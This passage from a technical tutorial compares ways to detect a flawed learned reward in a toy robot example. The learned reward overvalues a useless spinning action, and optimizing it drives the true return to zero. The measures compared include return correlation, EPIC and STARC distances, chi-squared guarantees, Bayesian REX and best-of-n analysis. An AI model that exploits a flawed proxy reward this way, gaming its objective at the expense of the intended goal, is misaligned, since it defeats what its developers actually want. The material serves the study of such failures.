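### Return correlation

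Over the six better trajectories, the true returns average 7.5 and the predicted ones 8.5. Multiplying each trajectory's two deviations from these averages and adding up gives the numerator of Pearson's correlation:

$$r=\frac{3.75+3.75-0.25-0.25+3.75+3.75}{\sqrt{17.5}\,\sqrt{17.5}}=\frac{14.5}{17.5}=0.83$$

The learned reward orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly. A tester would probably conclude that it extrapolates well, with a little noise. None of these trajectories has more than one spin, so the error changes a predicted return by at most 2, while progress varies by 5.

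Adding the two trajectories with many spins lowers the correlation to −0.73, and adding just the one that only spins lowers it to −0.64. Optimizing the learned reward would produce such trajectories, but a tester would include them only after suspecting that the reward overvalues spinning.

### EPIC and STARC distances

With one state, EPIC's canonical shaping subtracts the same constant from every action's reward. The distance then depends only on how the two rewards correlate over single steps, weighted by the coverage distribution. Suppose the coverage has 40% progress, 55% idling and 5% spins. The average true reward is 0.4, and the average learned reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.5. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the variances are 0.24 and 0.35, so

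$$\rho=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.24\times 0.35}}=0.69,\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{1-0.69}{2}}=0.39$$

The same calculation with other coverage distributions gives very different distances:

| Coverage | Progress | Spins | Correlation over steps | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare spins | 40% | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| More spins | 40% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| The four demonstrations | 25% | 5% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
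| The six better trajectories | 75% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 0.71 |

On the demonstrations, the EPIC distance is already 0.41, even though the learned and true returns have a correlation of 0.98. Adding up rewards over a trajectory hides an error that is clear at single steps. In this example, a tester who knows the true reward of each action learns more by comparing rewards at each step than by comparing returns.

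A distance of 0.14 would be harder to interpret because it falls between the ranges reported in the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, where learned rewards at distances up to 0.10 led to good policies and those at 0.40 or more led to bad ones. Even with an exact distance, we can't locate the point where training changes from success to failure. Raising the spin reward from 0.99 to 1.01 would move the uniform EPIC distance only from 0.496 to 0.504, but the regret would go from zero to total.

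EPIC's regret bound does not settle the matter either, because it is far above 10, the most any policy can lose. The bound requires discounting, so the ten steps become an endless run with γ = 0.9, in which constant progress is also worth 10. Always spinning has probability 1 under the learned reward's best policy and 0.005 under the coverage with rare spins, so K is 200. The bound is 16 × 200 × 0.63 × 0.14 × 10, or about 2,900. Under uniform coverage, K is 3 and the bound falls to 196, even though the distance is five times as large.

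For the STARC distance, value-adjusted levelling with a uniformly random policy subtracts the average reward of the three actions. The true reward for progress, idle and spin becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the learned reward becomes (0, −1, 1). Dividing each by its L₂ norm gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0, −0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is zero, so the distance is √(1 + 1 − 0) = 1.41 out of a maximum of 2. This is exactly twice the uniform EPIC distance, because the two methods remove the same differences when there is only one state.

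The geometry behind Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also shows how a reward that is merely "unrelated" to the true one can still lead to the worst policy. In this example, the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are always progressing, always idling and always spinning. At first, replacing idling with spinning raises the predicted return fastest, without reducing progress. Once no idling is left, only replacing progress with spinning raises the predicted return further, and this continues until no progress remains.

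### Training a policy on the learned reward

A policy fully optimized on the learned reward always spins. Its predicted return is 10 × 2 = 20 and its true return is 0, which is worse than the worst demonstration. The policy trained on the true reward gets 10 under both rewards, so the regret is 10 out of 10. Cross-scoring shows that the reward is at fault, not the optimizer, because the learned reward scores the useless policy above the perfect one. This result is unambiguous but requires full training.

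### Light optimization

Suppose a starting policy makes progress 40% of the time, idles 55% and spins 5%. Reweighting it exponentially, as before, multiplies each action's probability by e raised to β times its learned reward. For β = 1, the weights are 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 for progress, 0.55 for idling and 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369 for spinning. They add up to 2.007, so the probability of progress is 1.087/2.007 = 0.54 and the true return over ten steps is 5.4.

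| β | Progress | Idle | Spin | Predicted return | True return | Covariance of the returns | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 54% | 27% | 18% | 9.1 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 47% | 9% | 44% | 13.5 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 28% | 2% | 70% | 16.8 | 2.8 | −1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 19.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The covariance is ten times the probability of progress times the difference between the probabilities of idling and spinning. At the start that is 10 × 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 2.0. It reaches zero at β = 1.2, when the robot spins as often as it idles. The true return peaks there at 5.5, and over-optimization begins.

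The starting covariance predicts that the true return will rise at first, but not that it will later fall. Extending a straight line with a slope of 2.0 would give a true return of 8.0 at β = 2, but the actual value is 4.7. The policy becomes worse than the starting one at β = 2.4. A tester who measured the covariance at β = 1 and β = 2 would notice the reversal before then, but after the policy had lost some of its gain.

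The starting policy affects how much the true return first rises and when the warning appears. With 0.5% spins and 59.5% idling, the starting covariance is slightly higher, at 2.4, and the true return rises to 7.9 before it starts to fall at β = 2.4. When the exploit is rarer, the early results look better and the decline comes later. If the robot starts by choosing uniformly, the starting covariance is zero and every increase in β lowers the true return.

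The last column of the table comes from a theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues that needs true rewards only for the starting policy's behaviour. Let J and Ĵ be the true and predicted returns per step, σ and σ̂ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy π₀, and r their correlation there. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

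Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It is the sum, over all actions, of the ratio of the squared new probability to the old probability, minus 1 from the total. At β = 2, χ² is 3.41, r is 0.69, and the predicted return has risen by 0.85 per step. The bracket is 0.85/0.59 − √(0.52 × 3.41) = 0.10, so the true gain is at least 0.07 per step, or 0.7 over the trajectory. The actual gain is 0.74.

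The guaranteed return peaks at 5.2 near β = 1.3, so a developer who stopped there would have kept nearly all the available gain without measuring the true return of any later policy. The guarantee is probably this tight because the example has only three actions, which leaves few ways for the two rewards to differ. In larger problems, Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to justify a χ² penalty during training. In their traffic simulator, where unpenalized training had led to blocked on-ramps, the penalty raised the true reward from about −2,280 to −1,150. However, they report the best result from several penalty strengths, and identifying the best strength requires measuring the true reward.

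### A check without the true reward

Bayesian REX samples many rewards that fit the ranking, and the same method works here. Suppose only the spin reward is unknown, with a uniform prior from −3 to 3. Weighting each value by the probability it gives to the observed ranking produces a mean of about 1.2 and a 5th percentile of about −1. The policy that always spins then has a mean predicted return of about 12 and a lower bound of about −10, while constant progress returns 10 under every sampled reward. Spinning therefore ranks above progress by the mean but below it by the lower bound. The gap between spinning's mean and lower bound is wide because the ranking provides little information about spins, and it would be just as wide if spinning were actually good.

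### The measures side by side

| Measure | Result | What it needed to know | When it gave warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return correlation, six better trajectories | 0.83 | Their true returns | Never |
| Return correlation with two spinning trajectories added | −0.73 | True returns, and that spinning was worth testing | Before training |
| EPIC, 0.5% spins | 0.14 | True reward of each action | Before training, but faintly |
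| EPIC, 5% spins | 0.39 | The same | Before training |
| EPIC, uniform coverage | 0.71 | The same, for a list of all actions | Before training, clearly |
| STARC | 1.41 of 2 | The same, and the dynamics | Before training, clearly |
| Sampled rewards | Mean 12, lower bound −10 for spinning | The ranking and a range for the spin reward | Before training, as a doubt |
| Guarantee from the starting correlation | Peaks at β = 1.3 | True rewards under the starting policy, and how far the policy has moved | During training, near the peak |
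| Covariance under light optimization | 2.0, then 0.5, then −1.7 | True returns at each strength | Between β = 1 and β = 2 |
| Policy-based evaluation | Regret 10 of 10 | True return of the trained policy | After full training |

### What the example leaves out

Potential shaping doesn't matter here because, with a single state, it adds the same constant to the reward at every step. The complicated parts of EPIC and STARC therefore do almost nothing, and the two distances cannot give conflicting results as they do in larger environments.

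With many states, listing every action no longer covers all behaviour. EPIC's averages would also include impossible steps, the problem that led to DARD. The χ² in the guarantee changes too, because it has to compare how often each policy visits each state-action pair. Small changes in a policy's actions can add up to large changes in the states it visits. In a diabetes simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a policy only slightly more likely to give less insulin took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

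The figures above are exact, but a tester would have to estimate them from samples. If spins make up 0.5% of the steps, a sample of 100 steps has a 61% chance of containing none. The estimated EPIC distance would then be zero, and calculating the effect of light optimization from that sample would show the true return rising forever. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for best-of-n sampling, that a flaw confined to a top fraction δ of the scores has little effect until n is about 1/δ. If the robot draws n = 20 candidate actions at every step and takes the one with the highest learned reward, its true return is 3.6 when spins make up 5% of the candidates and 9.0 when they make up 0.5%. At 0.5%, spins do as much damage as they did at 5% only when n reaches about 200.

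Finally, this example was designed to fail, so it doesn't show how often real rewards fail. Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in public sets of language-model responses and occurred only in code generation. But those sets had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to reveal the effect of a flaw as rare as the spins in this example, at 0.5%.
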